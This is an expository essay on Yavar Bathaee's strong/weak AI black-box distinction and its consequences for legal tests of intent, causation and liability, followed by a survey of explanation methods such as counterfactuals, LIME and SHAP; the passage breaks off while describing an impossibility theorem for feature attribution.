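# Yavar Bathaee's distinction between strong and weak AI black boxes

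## Why learned models resist explanation, in Bathaee's account

In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are hidden. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term for systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain. Yavar Bathaee (2018), a lawyer who also has a degree in computer science and engineering, divided these systems into "strong" and "weak" black boxes in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. The distinction depends on how much an investigator can learn by probing a system.

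Bathaee argues that intent and causation, two of the most common tests in American law, may stop working when a machine makes a decision and no one can reconstruct its reasoning. Courts apply these tests to people, who write e-mails and memos and whom lawyers can cross-examine. A trained model provides no comparable evidence of its reasoning. Bathaee compares understanding such a model to understanding another intelligent species with different senses. He attributes this difficulty to how the systems come to make decisions.

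### Learning from data

The article imagines two computer programs that select students for a university. Both receive each applicant's SAT score (the standard American admissions test), grade-point average, and a number for how difficult the applicant's high school is. In one program, a programmer has written a rule that multiplies the SAT score by 10 and the grade average by 6, multiplies again to adjust for difficulty, and admits the top 10%. Anyone who reads this rule can work out its effects, including any the programmer may have overlooked. For example, grades hardly count, because a perfect SAT score of 1600 earns 16,000 points while a perfect grade average of 4.0 earns only 24.

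The other program has no such rule and must learn how to separate the students to admit from those to reject, using the same three facts about each applicant and a record of past admissions decisions. The programmer supplies only a learning procedure, which would run just as well on the results of a drug trial or an opinion poll.

Bathaee shows what such a procedure looks like with a program that predicts how fast a person can run a mile:

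Predicted mile time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

The program predicts the mile times of hundreds or thousands of people whose real times are on record, and adjusts the coefficients A, B and C until the error over all these examples is as small as possible. In least-squares regression, the best-known version, that error is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual times. The developer then tests the equation on people who were not among the examples, because a model is useful only if it generalises to new cases. Many learning programs sort cases into classes instead of predicting a quantity. For example, they put borrowers into credit-risk categories or pick out photographs that contain faces.

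This model is not opaque. Training set the values of A, B and C, but a person can still read them and see what they do. If C is two seconds, each extra year of age adds two seconds to the prediction. Learning from data therefore does not by itself make a model a black box, and something more is needed to explain opacity.

### The Black Box Problem and its two parts

Bathaee defines the Black Box Problem as an inability to fully understand how an AI makes its decisions and an inability to predict those decisions. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. One of the article's examples of older, rule-based AI is a chess program that evaluates every possible move and picks the best using a scoring formula. Its programmer understands each step but may still be unable to predict its move. Conversely, a bank clerk who has watched a credit model for a year might predict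 most of its refusals without knowing how it reaches them.

The difference between predicting a model's decisions and understanding them matters because foreseeability tests depend on prediction, while tests that examine someone's reasons for a decision require understanding. Bathaee traces failures of prediction and understanding to two features of modern models, complexity and dimensionality, and illustrates each with one widely used type of algorithm.

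### Complexity

Bathaee's example of complexity is the deep neural network. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each of several input numbers by a coefficient, adds the results, and outputs a number that depends on the sum. The idea came from a simplified picture of nerve cells, but the artificial neuron is not meant to simulate a real one. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Networks with several layers became practical in the mid-1980s, when researchers took up a neglected method from 1974 that starts from the error at the output and works backwards, adjusting the coefficients layer by layer.

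If a network with two layers of 1,000 neurons replaced the readable equation above for predicting mile times, height would have 1,000 coefficients instead of one, each linking it to a neuron in the first layer. Another million coefficients would link the first layer to the second, and 1,000 more would link the second layer to the prediction. Someone could print out all 1,004,000 coefficients, including those for body weight and age, and still not find where the network handles height. This network is small even by the standards of 2018, when, by Bathaee's figures, modern networks could have tens of thousands of neurons and the largest hundreds of thousands, though most still had fewer than a frog.

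Bathaee claims that no single neuron encodes a distinct part of the decision, which makes a network harder to explain than its size alone would. In this arrangement, called distributed representation, many features together represent each input, and each feature helps represent many different inputs. As a result, one usually cannot point to a neuron or a group of neurons and say what was important to the decision.

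Bathaee compares a neural network's knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. A cyclist can describe the process in detailed steps, but a beginner still has to learn by practising and falling off. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this "knowing how", as opposed to "knowing that". Bathaee treats a neural network's knowledge as "knowing how", which mostly cannot be reduced to instructions.

The bicycle comparison is apt in that a neural network's skill is also hard to put into instructions, but it is misleading about access to what has been learned. Nobody can read off the connections in a cyclist's brain or copy them into a beginner, whereas the developer of a neural network has every coefficient on file, and a copy of that file performs exactly as well as the original. The developer lacks a description short enough for a person to follow. This obstacle is weaker than the one the bicycle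 suggests, because a better method of summarising the coefficients could in principle remove it.

Bathaee also allows that a layer or cluster of neurons may encode something recognisable, such as an eye or an arm in a photograph. A footnote adds that one can sometimes examine what a group of neurons in an image-recognition network has identified, although even these networks pick out features that look like visual noise to people. The argument from complexity therefore rests on an empirical claim about what neurons usually encode.

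### Dimensionality

In Bathaee's view, a model much simpler than a neural network can still be a black box. His example is the support vector machine, a classification method that dates from the 1960s and took its modern form in the early 1990s. The article introduces it with a program that distinguishes men from women by height and weight. Each person is a point on a graph, with height on one axis and weight on the other, and the men and women form two clusters. The program draws a line between the clusters and classifies a new person by which side of the line their point falls on.

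Many lines may separate the same two clusters without error. The support vector machine picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance between the line and the nearest points on either side. A line that passes very close to some known cases is likely to misclassify new cases near them, so the line with the widest margin will probably classify new people most accurately.

With two variables, the boundary is a line. With a third, such as age, it is a flat plane through a three-dimensional cloud of points. With 17 variables, or 1,000, no one can picture it. People can look at only three dimensions at a time, or compress them all into three and lose information. The boundary can also be curved, using the kernel trick, which compares cases with one another in a transformed space. Bathaee concludes that a support vector machine with dozens or perhaps hundreds of variables would be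 a black box, even though it is a "shallow" model with none of the layers of a deep network. He adds in a footnote that such a model can only be described mathematically, and that in many cases even an expert would probably fail to do so.

### Picturing a boundary and explaining it

The step from "no one can picture the boundary" to "no one can explain the decision" does not hold for flat boundaries. A linear support vector machine, the kind that draws them, classifies a case by computing a score:

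Score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ × x₁₀₀₀ + b

Each x is one of the 1,000 variables, each w is the coefficient learned for it in training, and b is a constant. A positive score puts the case in one class and a negative score in the other. This is the mile-time equation with more terms. Each variable has a single coefficient, which shows which way and how strongly it pushes the decision. Anyone with the coefficients and a calculator can predict the model's output exactly. Neither half of the Black Box Problem is obviously present, although the boundary between the classes lies in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

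Chemists were interpreting such models well before 2018. Rosenbaum, Hinselmann and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting linear support vector machine models with heat map molecule coloring*, stated that linear support vector machines are "no black box", because each feature has its own coefficient, but that nonlinear ones are black boxes. They described molecules by the small substructures they contain, using an encoding that allowed about four million features. They trained one model on 4,337 compounds to distinguish those that cause mutations from those that do not. For each chemical bond, they added up the coefficients of all the substructures containing it and coloured the bond from red to green according to the total, so that a chemist could see which parts of the molecule had driven the classification.

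Rosenbaum and colleagues also found that, on large and varied collections of compounds, picking out the substructures with the largest coefficients did not give interpretable results. Some substructures predicted a good deal in combination but nothing alone. Others overlapped, so the model might divide the importance of one piece of chemistry among several near-duplicates, each of which then looked minor. Adding up the coefficients for each bond avoided this problem, but only because the researchers knew how the features related to one another.

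Curvature causes the difficulty that Bathaee attributes to the number of variables. If the boundary in the height and weight example is curved, anyone can still draw it on paper, but height no longer has a single coefficient. Ten extra centimetres may change the classification of a light person and make no difference to a heavy one. A flat boundary in 1,000 dimensions is impossible to picture, but it still has a simple reading because each variable has a single coefficient.

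Some curved boundaries are easier to explain than others. In *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016) counted a model as explainable if its decision is a sum of contributions that each depend on one or two variables. Linear models meet that standard exactly, and so do second-degree polynomial models, the most mildly curved of the polynomial kind. More flexible models leave a remainder that involves three or more variables at once, so they can be explained this way only if ignoring the remainder doesn't spoil the predictions. In the experiments, whether it could be ignored depended on the settings chosen in training. When several settings predicted equally well, the smoother ones were more likely to give an explainable model, so a developer has some control over how opaque the finished model is.

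Bathaee's position has some support. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Lipton (2016) distinguished taking in a whole model at once from making sense of each part. Even someone who understands every term in a sum of 1,000 terms cannot take in the whole sum at once, and Lipton held that a linear model with enough variables could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) also describes linear models with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms as "not that interpretable anymore". A jury might well find the same of a model with 1,000 coefficients. But this difficulty comes from the length of the list, and sorting or trimming the list eases it, whereas no one can ease the limits of visual imagination in that way.

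A more serious reservation is that coefficients can be misread. Lipton pointed out that the link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, showed that a linear model can give a large coefficient to a variable unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, so age will receive a coefficient. Someone who reads the list of coefficients may conclude that the model treats age as a sign of disease, when it only uses age to adjust the reading. The same could happen with race or sex, where a court would care a great deal about the difference.

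None of this makes the linear model opaque in Bathaee's sense. If the recorded age changes and the other inputs stay the same, the coefficient gives the exact change in the score. Explaining why the model includes age also requires knowledge of the training data. Dimensionality is therefore a poor second cause of the Black Box Problem if it means only a large number of variables, and a better one if those variables also interact. In that second sense it is close to complexity, because the layers of a neural network also produce interactions among inputs.

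### The forecast of growing opacity

Bathaee expects AI to become less transparent as it becomes more capable, because networks will probably grow more complex and the number of dimensions will grow as models take in more data. In places he writes only that the future "may" bring less transparency, or that it is unclear whether deep networks will become easier to audit. Elsewhere he finds reason to believe only that complexity will increase. He also suggests that the most powerful systems may turn out much like the human brain, exceptionally good at learning and very bad at passing on what they have learned.

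Much of Bathaee's case against regulating transparency directly depends on the forecast that better performance will require larger and more opaque networks. If that is right, a legal minimum of transparency would push developers towards smaller, weaker designs and would in practice ban improvement. Bathaee therefore treats opacity as a condition that the law will have to adapt its tests to.

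## Strong and weak black boxes, and what the difference changes in law

Bathaee divides the Black Box Problem into a strong and a weak form because he thinks how far the law must adapt depends on how opaque a system is. He expects tests of intent and causation to fail completely in most cases involving a strong black box, where investigators can learn nothing about a decision. The tests may still work to a limited extent if the black box is weak and investigators can learn something about the decision.

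### The two definitions

A strong black box is an AI whose decision-making is "entirely opaque to humans". Nobody can determine how it reached a decision, which information would have changed the decision had it been different, or how the variables it processed rank in importance. Bathaee adds that nobody can analyse such a system even after the event by reverse engineering its outputs.

A weak black box is also opaque, but an investigator can reverse engineer or probe it to obtain "a loose ranking of the importance of the variables". That ranking may give the investigator a "limited and imprecise ability to predict" the box's decisions.

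The line between strong and weak black boxes depends on what later analysis can recover, not on who is looking. Both kinds can baffle the people who built them, so "weak" does not mean opaque only to outsiders. Until someone probes a weak black box, its developer may understand it no better than a customer does.

In a footnote, Bathaee calls the two categories "idealizations" and allows that a real system may have only some of the features he lists. He needs this qualification because people may be able to learn some of the three things a strong black box hides but not the others. Suppose a sentencing program recommends prison for every defendant with more than five previous convictions, and for anyone else only if the person is unemployed and lives in a certain zip code (a US postal district). Suppose also that 40 of every 1,000 defendants are unemployed and have five convictions or fewer.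 Any sensible ranking of the factors would put convictions far above zip code, because zip code makes no difference to 960 of the 1,000 defendants, but it determines whether the program recommends prison for the other 40.

Someone who had only the ranking of the variables would not know whether a different zip code would have kept a particular defendant out of prison. An expert could discover that about one defendant without learning how the variables rank across all defendants. Neither discovery would reveal the program's rule. The definition of a weak black box requires only that the ranking can be found.

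### Cases the definitions leave open

Suppose a bank overwrites its credit model every week and keeps no copies. When a rejected applicant sues, nobody can probe the model that rejected her. Bathaee seems to treat strength as a property of the system, not of the surviving evidence, although his definition, read literally, makes this model a strong black box because nobody can now find out how it decided. He discusses the missing copy as a separate problem, and writes that with a strong black box the inquiry would be impossible "in any event". If strength is a property of the system, the bank had a weak black box and destroyed the means of probing it. The applicant can't find out why she was rejected whether the model was weak or strong, but a rule requiring banks to keep copies would help only if it was weak.

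An owner may also refuse to disclose a model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Bathaee cites, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a prediction of reoffending although neither the court nor the defendant had seen the data and method behind it. The only safeguard was a written warning to the judge. The secret formula might be as simple as the mile-time equation, and the company that owned it might understand it perfectly, but a defendant could learn no more about it than about a strong black box. A court could remove this kind of opacity by ordering the company to disclose the formula.

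A model is harder to classify if an expert can examine it freely but cannot get a stable ranking of its variables. She may find that one applicant would have received a loan with $2,000 more income, but that the ranking changes with each group of applicants she tests. The model is not a strong black box, because she has found an outcome-determinative factor, and it is not a weak one, because she has no general ranking. Her finding is more useful for that applicant's lawsuit than a ranking would be.

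In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell had already distinguished three kinds of opacity, which come from corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way learning algorithms work at scale. Disclosure can overcome secrecy, and an expert can make up for a judge's inability to read code, but neither is enough when even an expert cannot follow the model. The division into strong and weak black boxes applies only to this third kind.

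In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system: the algorithm it follows as a whole, how the code carries out that algorithm, and how the program actually ran on one occasion, with its particular data and hardware. Creel calls the last kind run transparency. It matters most in a lawsuit over a past decision, and a snapshot of the model, kept with the original inputs, provides much of it.

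### What a ranking adds to a claim about intent

Bathaee applies his categories to a series of hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a designer builds a trading program from deep neural networks to profit from shares, and gives it price data, news feeds and a Twitter account. Within months it makes money consistently. It places orders and rapidly withdraws some of them, and it has learned to retweet news articles before and after its trades, a behavior its designer never planned. Then a share it often trades crashes within seconds, and the program profits. Investors sue for securities fraud, alleging that the program manipulated the market with phantom orders and spread false statements.

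The investors have to prove a fraudulent state of mind, and since a program has none, they must look to the designer's. If the program is a strong black box, nobody can tell why it retweeted anything. If it is a weak one, an expert might establish what sort of tweet it tended to retweet, but not its overall strategy. Bathaee concludes that there would almost never be liability in either case.

Even if the expert recovered the program's whole strategy, the investors would be little better off, because their claim depends on what the designer wanted and the strategy would show only what the program had learned. In *United States v. Coscia*, the only criminal conviction for "spoofing" (placing orders with the intent to withdraw them) when Bathaee wrote, the evidence of intent came from the programmer, who testified that the trader had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

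Designers may still be liable without such evidence against them. Bathaee writes later in the article that a trader who suspects a program of spoofing and does nothing to monitor or limit it may be wilfully blind, which can be evidence of unlawful intent. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue more broadly that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's mental state, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring something like intent from the outside. They would score an AI system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, and use the average to decide how much oversight it needs. They have not yet validated the scale, and a high score would not establish what any person intended. But to the extent that courts can rely on observed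 conduct, it matters less whether anyone can rank a system's variables.

Some legal tests concern the basis of a decision. In Bathaee's example, a bank uses AI to appraise the homes behind a mortgage-backed security and includes the valuations in its offering documents. The valuations prove wrong and an investor sues. American courts treat a valuation as an opinion, so a bank that sincerely believed its valuations is not liable merely because they were wrong. But under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincere opinion can mislead by omitting facts about how the speaker formed it. The investor alleges that the program ignored the homes' floor area. The bank replies that the program had those figures, and if the program is a weak black box, the bank may be able to add that it gave floor area less weight than the number of bathrooms.

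Bathaee argues that the investor still could not prove that the program gave floor area too little weight. He is right that the ranking would not prove it, because larger homes tend to have more bathrooms, and a model that ranks bathrooms first may be accounting for size through them. But he goes too far in adding that no one could prove the program too inaccurate to rely on. Anyone with the appraisals and the sale prices of similar homes can measure its accuracy without examining how the model works. If the bank knew of poor results and did not disclose them, it omitted a fact about the basis of its opinion.

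A ranking of the AI's inputs by importance might help even in a case where Bathaee sees no use for one. Suppose a dominant software company uses AI to remove poorly performing features from its product, and the program removes a feature that a competitor relies on. Under antitrust law, liability can depend on whether the company's business reason was a pretext. Bathaee holds that if the AI is a black box, no one can verify why it removed the feature. But if the program received figures for both performance and profit, and an expert found that profit ranked far higher, that would weaken the company's claim that it was only looking for slow code, though it would not prove a plan to harm the competitor.

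A ranking is less useful to a criminal defendant whose judge consulted a sentencing program. The program learned from years of sentences, and if those were racially biased, it may repeat the bias by relying on zip code, which correlates with race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law with neutral aims but racially unequal effects is unconstitutional only if there is evidence of discriminatory intent. With a weak black box, the defendant might learn that zip code ranked third or fourth in importance. Bathaee objects that this would not prove intent, since it might only reflect that many laws burden poorer people more. The ranking also would not show what decided this particular sentence. In any case, most such claims would fail before an expert could examine the program.

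The main obstacle here is proving intent, not opacity. If the judge followed a printed formula with a large coefficient for zip code, the defendant could read the coefficient but would still have no proof that the judge meant to discriminate. Bathaee acknowledges in a footnote that courts often dismiss these claims even when people alone made the decision.

### Reliance, standing and the snapshot

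The difference between strong and weak black boxes matters most in claims that require proof of reliance. Bathaee imagines a large investor that uses AI to choose securities and buys into a company whose research project is a sham. To recover for fraud, the investor must prove that it relied on the company's false statements. The program's data included the company's research spending, but the program may have given that figure no weight. If the program is a strong black box, nobody can tell whether the figure affected its decision. Requiring the company to disprove reliance would not solve the problem, because the company could not do so either.

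If the program is a weak black box, a ranking of its inputs may suggest that research spending mattered, but the company can still argue that nothing proves the spending determined the outcome. Bathaee writes that the investor can overcome this argument only with a snapshot, a copy of the model preserved from the time of the purchase. An expert could then change the inputs and see whether the decision changes.

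The expert can test reliance without ranking the inputs, by running the snapshot on the original data and then again with truthful figures for the research project. If the program no longer buys, the false figures were outcome-determinative. If it still buys, the claim of reliance is hard to sustain. Choosing the truthful figures takes some judgement, because a sham project may have affected several inputs at once, including forecasts and news reports. But the experiment addresses the legal question directly, and it would work even on the credit model above that yielded no stable ranking. The investor therefore needs the snapshot and the data more than it needs a weak black box as Bathaee defines one. This investor owns the program and can keep a copy, but the buyer of mortgage-backed securities and the sentenced defendant depend on someone else having kept one.

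In federal court, even if an expert could probe an AI system, the probing may come too late to help the plaintiff. Article III of the US Constitution requires plaintiffs to have an injury "fairly traceable" to the conduct they challenge. Judges often decide whether the injury meets this test from the written complaint alone, before the plaintiff can obtain evidence. Bathaee imagines a federal agency that uses AI to allocate oil-drilling rights, and a neighbouring landowner whose property is damaged as a result. In such a case, an expert would not normally audit the program at the complaint stage.

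The example is not entirely convincing. A court could arguably trace the damage to the drilling, and the drilling to the agency's licence, without knowing why the program chose that plot. The program's opacity is a more serious problem for a plaintiff who claims that the program weighed the information wrongly.

Bathaee does not distinguish strong from weak black boxes when he discusses proximate cause, the rule that limits liability to harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. Ranking a weak black box's variables by importance before the system goes into use might warn its developer of some harms, but a ranking obtained after an accident cannot by itself establish what was foreseeable beforehand.

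### The liability table

Bathaee drops the distinction when he turns to reform. He proposes a sliding scale that combines the AI's transparency with the amount of human supervision, and sketches it in a four-cell table, paraphrased here.

| | Transparent AI | Black-box AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Courts apply the traditional tests of intent and causation. | Using the AI without understanding it bears on the creator's or user's intent and on whether the harm was foreseeable. |
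| **Less supervision** | Courts relax the tests and ask whether the creator or user was negligent, as an employer can be in supervising staff. | Liability is broad, and the creator or user bears the risks of opacity. |

Strong and weak black boxes appear in the same column. Bathaee describes degrees of transparency, so a weak black box might belong nearer the middle, but he does not explain how a court should treat it differently. His more detailed proposals do not require ranking black boxes either. Where the law requires a reason for conduct, using an autonomous black box would count as initial evidence that its user had no sufficient justification beyond the system's past accuracy. The user would then have to prove that the decision was justified. For proximate cause, a court would consider whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of letting a black box operate by itself, even if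 nobody could have foreseen the particular harm.

Under these rules, a company would gain little in court from using a weak black box instead of a strong one, unless a ranking helped it justify a decision. *The Black Box Conundrum*, a post on a legal blog, nonetheless suggests that companies consider "weak" designs, which they can test for bias, though it accepts that these may perform worse. Bathaee's later article *Artificial Intelligence Opinion Liability* (2020) returns to the home appraisal problem and again argues that opacity separates an AI's opinion from the intent of the people behind it.

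### Liability without a state of mind

Opacity matters less where liability does not depend on anyone's reasons. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that existing tort law can resolve many of the supposed black-box obstacles with little or no modification. A court can judge whether a company acted reasonably, whether a product's design was defective, or whether a chatbot defamed someone. When liability depends on outcomes like these, the court need not reconstruct the AI's decision-making.

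Much of Bathaee's case survives this objection, because he draws most of his examples from securities, antitrust and constitutional law, where the rules do refer to intent, reasons or reliance. The objection is stronger for ordinary accidents. Even there, the victim of a self-driving car crash may have to show that a software defect caused it, and opacity can make that difficult.

Bathaee rejects a general rule of strict liability, under which the creator of an AI would pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault. Such a rule encourages people to take precautions or buy insurance, but he argues that a developer who cannot foresee an AI's behaviour can do neither properly. He also fears that only large companies could afford the risk. The insurance argument is weaker than it looks, because an insurer needs to know how often a system causes harm and how much the harm costs, and a manufacturer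 can count crashes per million miles without being able to explain any of them. The argument works better for new systems with no record and for rare but enormous losses. Bathaee makes an exception for dangerous settings. If an autonomous AI performs a medical procedure or trades in a highly interconnected market, he would hold its user or creator liable as an employer is for an employee, and he accepts that this would amount to strict liability.

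Cvetković (2025), in *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage*, repeats the division into strong and weak black boxes but favours strict liability more than Bathaee does, because opacity makes negligence hard to prove. The article is about Serbian law, under which the owner of a "dangerous object" can be liable without fault and the defendant has to disprove causation. A judge applying that rule to an AI would have to decide how dangerous the AI was, and could do so without a ranking of its variables.

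The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) also makes manufacturers liable without fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must still prove a defect, their damage and a causal link between the two, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. According to the directive's preamble, claimants in AI cases need not explain the system's particular characteristics or how these make proof harder. They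 therefore need not establish whether the system is a strong or a weak black box, but a manufacturer that can probe its own model has a better chance of rebutting the presumption.

The directive entered into force in December 2024 and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market after that date. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Under the revised directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial loss or for discrimination alone. It could help a patient injured by a defective surgical robot, but not the investors or the sentenced defendant in Bathaee's examples.

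## What testing a model from outside reveals

Anyone with query access to a model, meaning they can run it on inputs of their choice and see the outputs, can always learn something about it. This includes its manufacturer. With query access to a credit model, an expert can change only the income on a loan application and record how far the score moves. She can do the same for every other input on thousands of applications, then rank the inputs by the average size of their effects. Because this produces a ranking of the variables, a model that someone can query would be at most a weak black box by Bathaee's definitions, which suggests that strong black boxes hardly exist.

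### Interacting inputs, pixels and words

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that work together. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and one applicant has both. Removing either from her application changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal. Testing other applicants helps, because removing the bankruptcy reverses the decision for someone who has no unpaid judgment. If a model's output depends on an input, changing that input alone must make a difference in some case, but finding that case may take a long search, since thirty yes-or-no inputs can combine in more than a billion ways.

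The ranking also depends on which cases the expert tests. In the sentencing example above, zip code mattered to only 40 defendants in 1,000, but it would rank near the top if she tested only those 40. But Bathaee asks only for a "loose" ranking, so interactions make the ranking less useful but not impossible.

A more serious difficulty is that ranking inputs explains little when each input means little on its own. A credit model takes the same few meaningful inputs for every applicant, but an image classifier takes pixels. Changing one pixel in a million will usually have almost no effect, and ranking all million by importance would not show whether the model had recognised a dog by its ears or by the grass behind it. The expert can cover whole regions of the picture instead, but then she has chosen the variables herself, and dividing the picture differently may change the ranking.

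A model that reads text may have no fixed list of variables to rank. The seventh word of one news article doesn't correspond to the seventh word of the next, and the effect of a word like "not" depends on the rest of the sentence. An expert testing Bathaee's trading program, which reads news feeds, might find that deleting a certain sentence would have stopped a certain trade. She would then know that the sentence was outcome-determinative for that trade, but she would still have no general ranking of variables, so the program would fit neither of Bathaee's definitions.

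### Missing access and Kroll's case against inscrutability

People often can't query a model, as with the secret sentencing formula and the overwritten credit model above. But the owners of both could have run them, because any model that makes decisions has to accept inputs and return outputs. The argument therefore still holds for the systems themselves.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) went further in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, arguing that "no system is wholly inscrutable". In his view, opacity comes from the choices of the people who control a system and from their power over those it affects. He considers even complexity a choice, since aircraft contain very complex software that still meets strict safety guarantees. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can build any system, including one that uses randomness, to reproduce its past behaviour exactly. Kroll calls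 it malpractice not to do so where it matters.

Kroll distinguishes understanding a system through its design from understanding it through its inputs, outputs and effects. Design records can show what the developers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. Outsiders seldom see these records, but they can sometimes measure the effects. For example, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. ProPublica did not need to run the program to discover this. Kroll accepts that such audits cannot guarantee a full account of how a system works.

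Kroll's argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be held responsible for what an opaque system does. Design documents and test results are evidence about people, so a court trying to establish a trader's intent would learn more from them than from a ranking of the model's inputs. The argument deals less well with strong black boxes as Bathaee defines them, because a bank may have excellent records of why it adopted a credit model and still be unable to say which fact led the model to refuse a particular applicant. Kroll thinks explaining each decision is often unnecessary, but some of the legal tests that concern Bathaee require it.

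### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant does not need a ranking of all the inputs to find out what would have changed her result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have produced a different decision. In their example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, appeared in the same issue of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology as Bathaee's article.

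To find such a statement, a computer searches for the altered input that is closest to the original and gives the desired output. It looks for the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few variables.

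They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. By their count, the network had 40 neurons and 941 weights, too many to explain to a student one by one. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. The three white students needed only a different LSAT score, while the two black students needed a different LSAT score and to be white. One of the black students had an LSAT score of 28, and the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white.

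Changing a student's race adds to the distance, so the search would have left race alone if race had no effect on the prediction. The two counterfactuals therefore show that the network's treatment of the black students depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignored race. The same network produced counterfactuals for white students that did not mention it. So a bank could not clear itself by pointing out that a refused applicant's counterfactual left race unchanged. An expert who suspects that race mattered should change race alone and run the model again.

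The result also depends on how the search measures distance. With plain squared differences, the search tended to change the grade-point average, which varies over a much smaller range than the LSAT score, and it produced a required average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. It also gave some students fractional or negative values for race, until the researchers allowed only the two values in the data.

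For an image classifier, the nearest input with a different output often looks the same as the original to a person, with only tiny changes to many pixels. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations of image classifiers. Their search for counterfactuals also relied on the network's gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each input. Someone with only query access can estimate the gradients by making small changes to the input, but needs more queries.

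*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a person may be unable to change one input without changing others. Someone who moves to a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her length of employment, and the model may reject her again. Advice to earn more can also fail if the model's score does not keep rising with income. These problems are serious for a person seeking advice but less so for a court, which can ask what the model would have done if one recorded fact were different and everything else stayed the same. The paper also notes that giving people many counterfactuals, or letting them explore changes freely, may eventually reveal the whole model, so companies have a reason to restrict the access that outside testing needs.

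### Feature attribution

Feature attribution comes closer to Bathaee's ranking. It scores each input's contribution to a particular output, and an expert can rank the inputs by the size of their scores. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, need only query access. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The equation's coefficients are the scores.

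SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. To measure an input's contribution, SHAP compares the model's output when the input has its real value with the output when that value is replaced by values from other cases. It then averages the difference over every combination of the other inputs. With 20 inputs, there are more than 500,000 combinations for each one, so practical versions use a sample.

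Bathaee expects a ranking to allow some prediction of a weak black box's decisions. A simple model of house prices shows why it may not:

Price = 50,000 + 100 × square feet + 10,000 × bathrooms

Suppose the average house has 1,500 square feet and two bathrooms and costs $220,000. A house with 2,000 square feet and two bathrooms costs $270,000. SHAP splits the $50,000 difference between the inputs by comparing each one with its average. It assigns all $50,000 to the extra 500 square feet. It assigns $0 to the bathrooms because the house has the average number, even though adding one would raise the price by $10,000.

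SHAP correctly explains why this house costs more than the average one, not how much another bathroom would add to its price. Confusing the two could matter in Bathaee's lawsuit over home appraisals, where the investor alleges that the program ignored floor area. For a house of exactly average size, this model's attribution for floor area would be 0, although floor area affects every price the model gives.

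The example depends on the house having exactly the average number of bathrooms. With three bathrooms, the attribution would be $10,000, and anyone who knew the model was linear could work out the value of each bathroom. Averaging the sizes of the attributions over many houses would also show that bathrooms matter. The problem is harder to solve with more flexible models.

### The impossibility theorem

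*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution may tell us nothing about how a model responds to a change in an input. The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, that have two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some comparison data. Second, if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's term.

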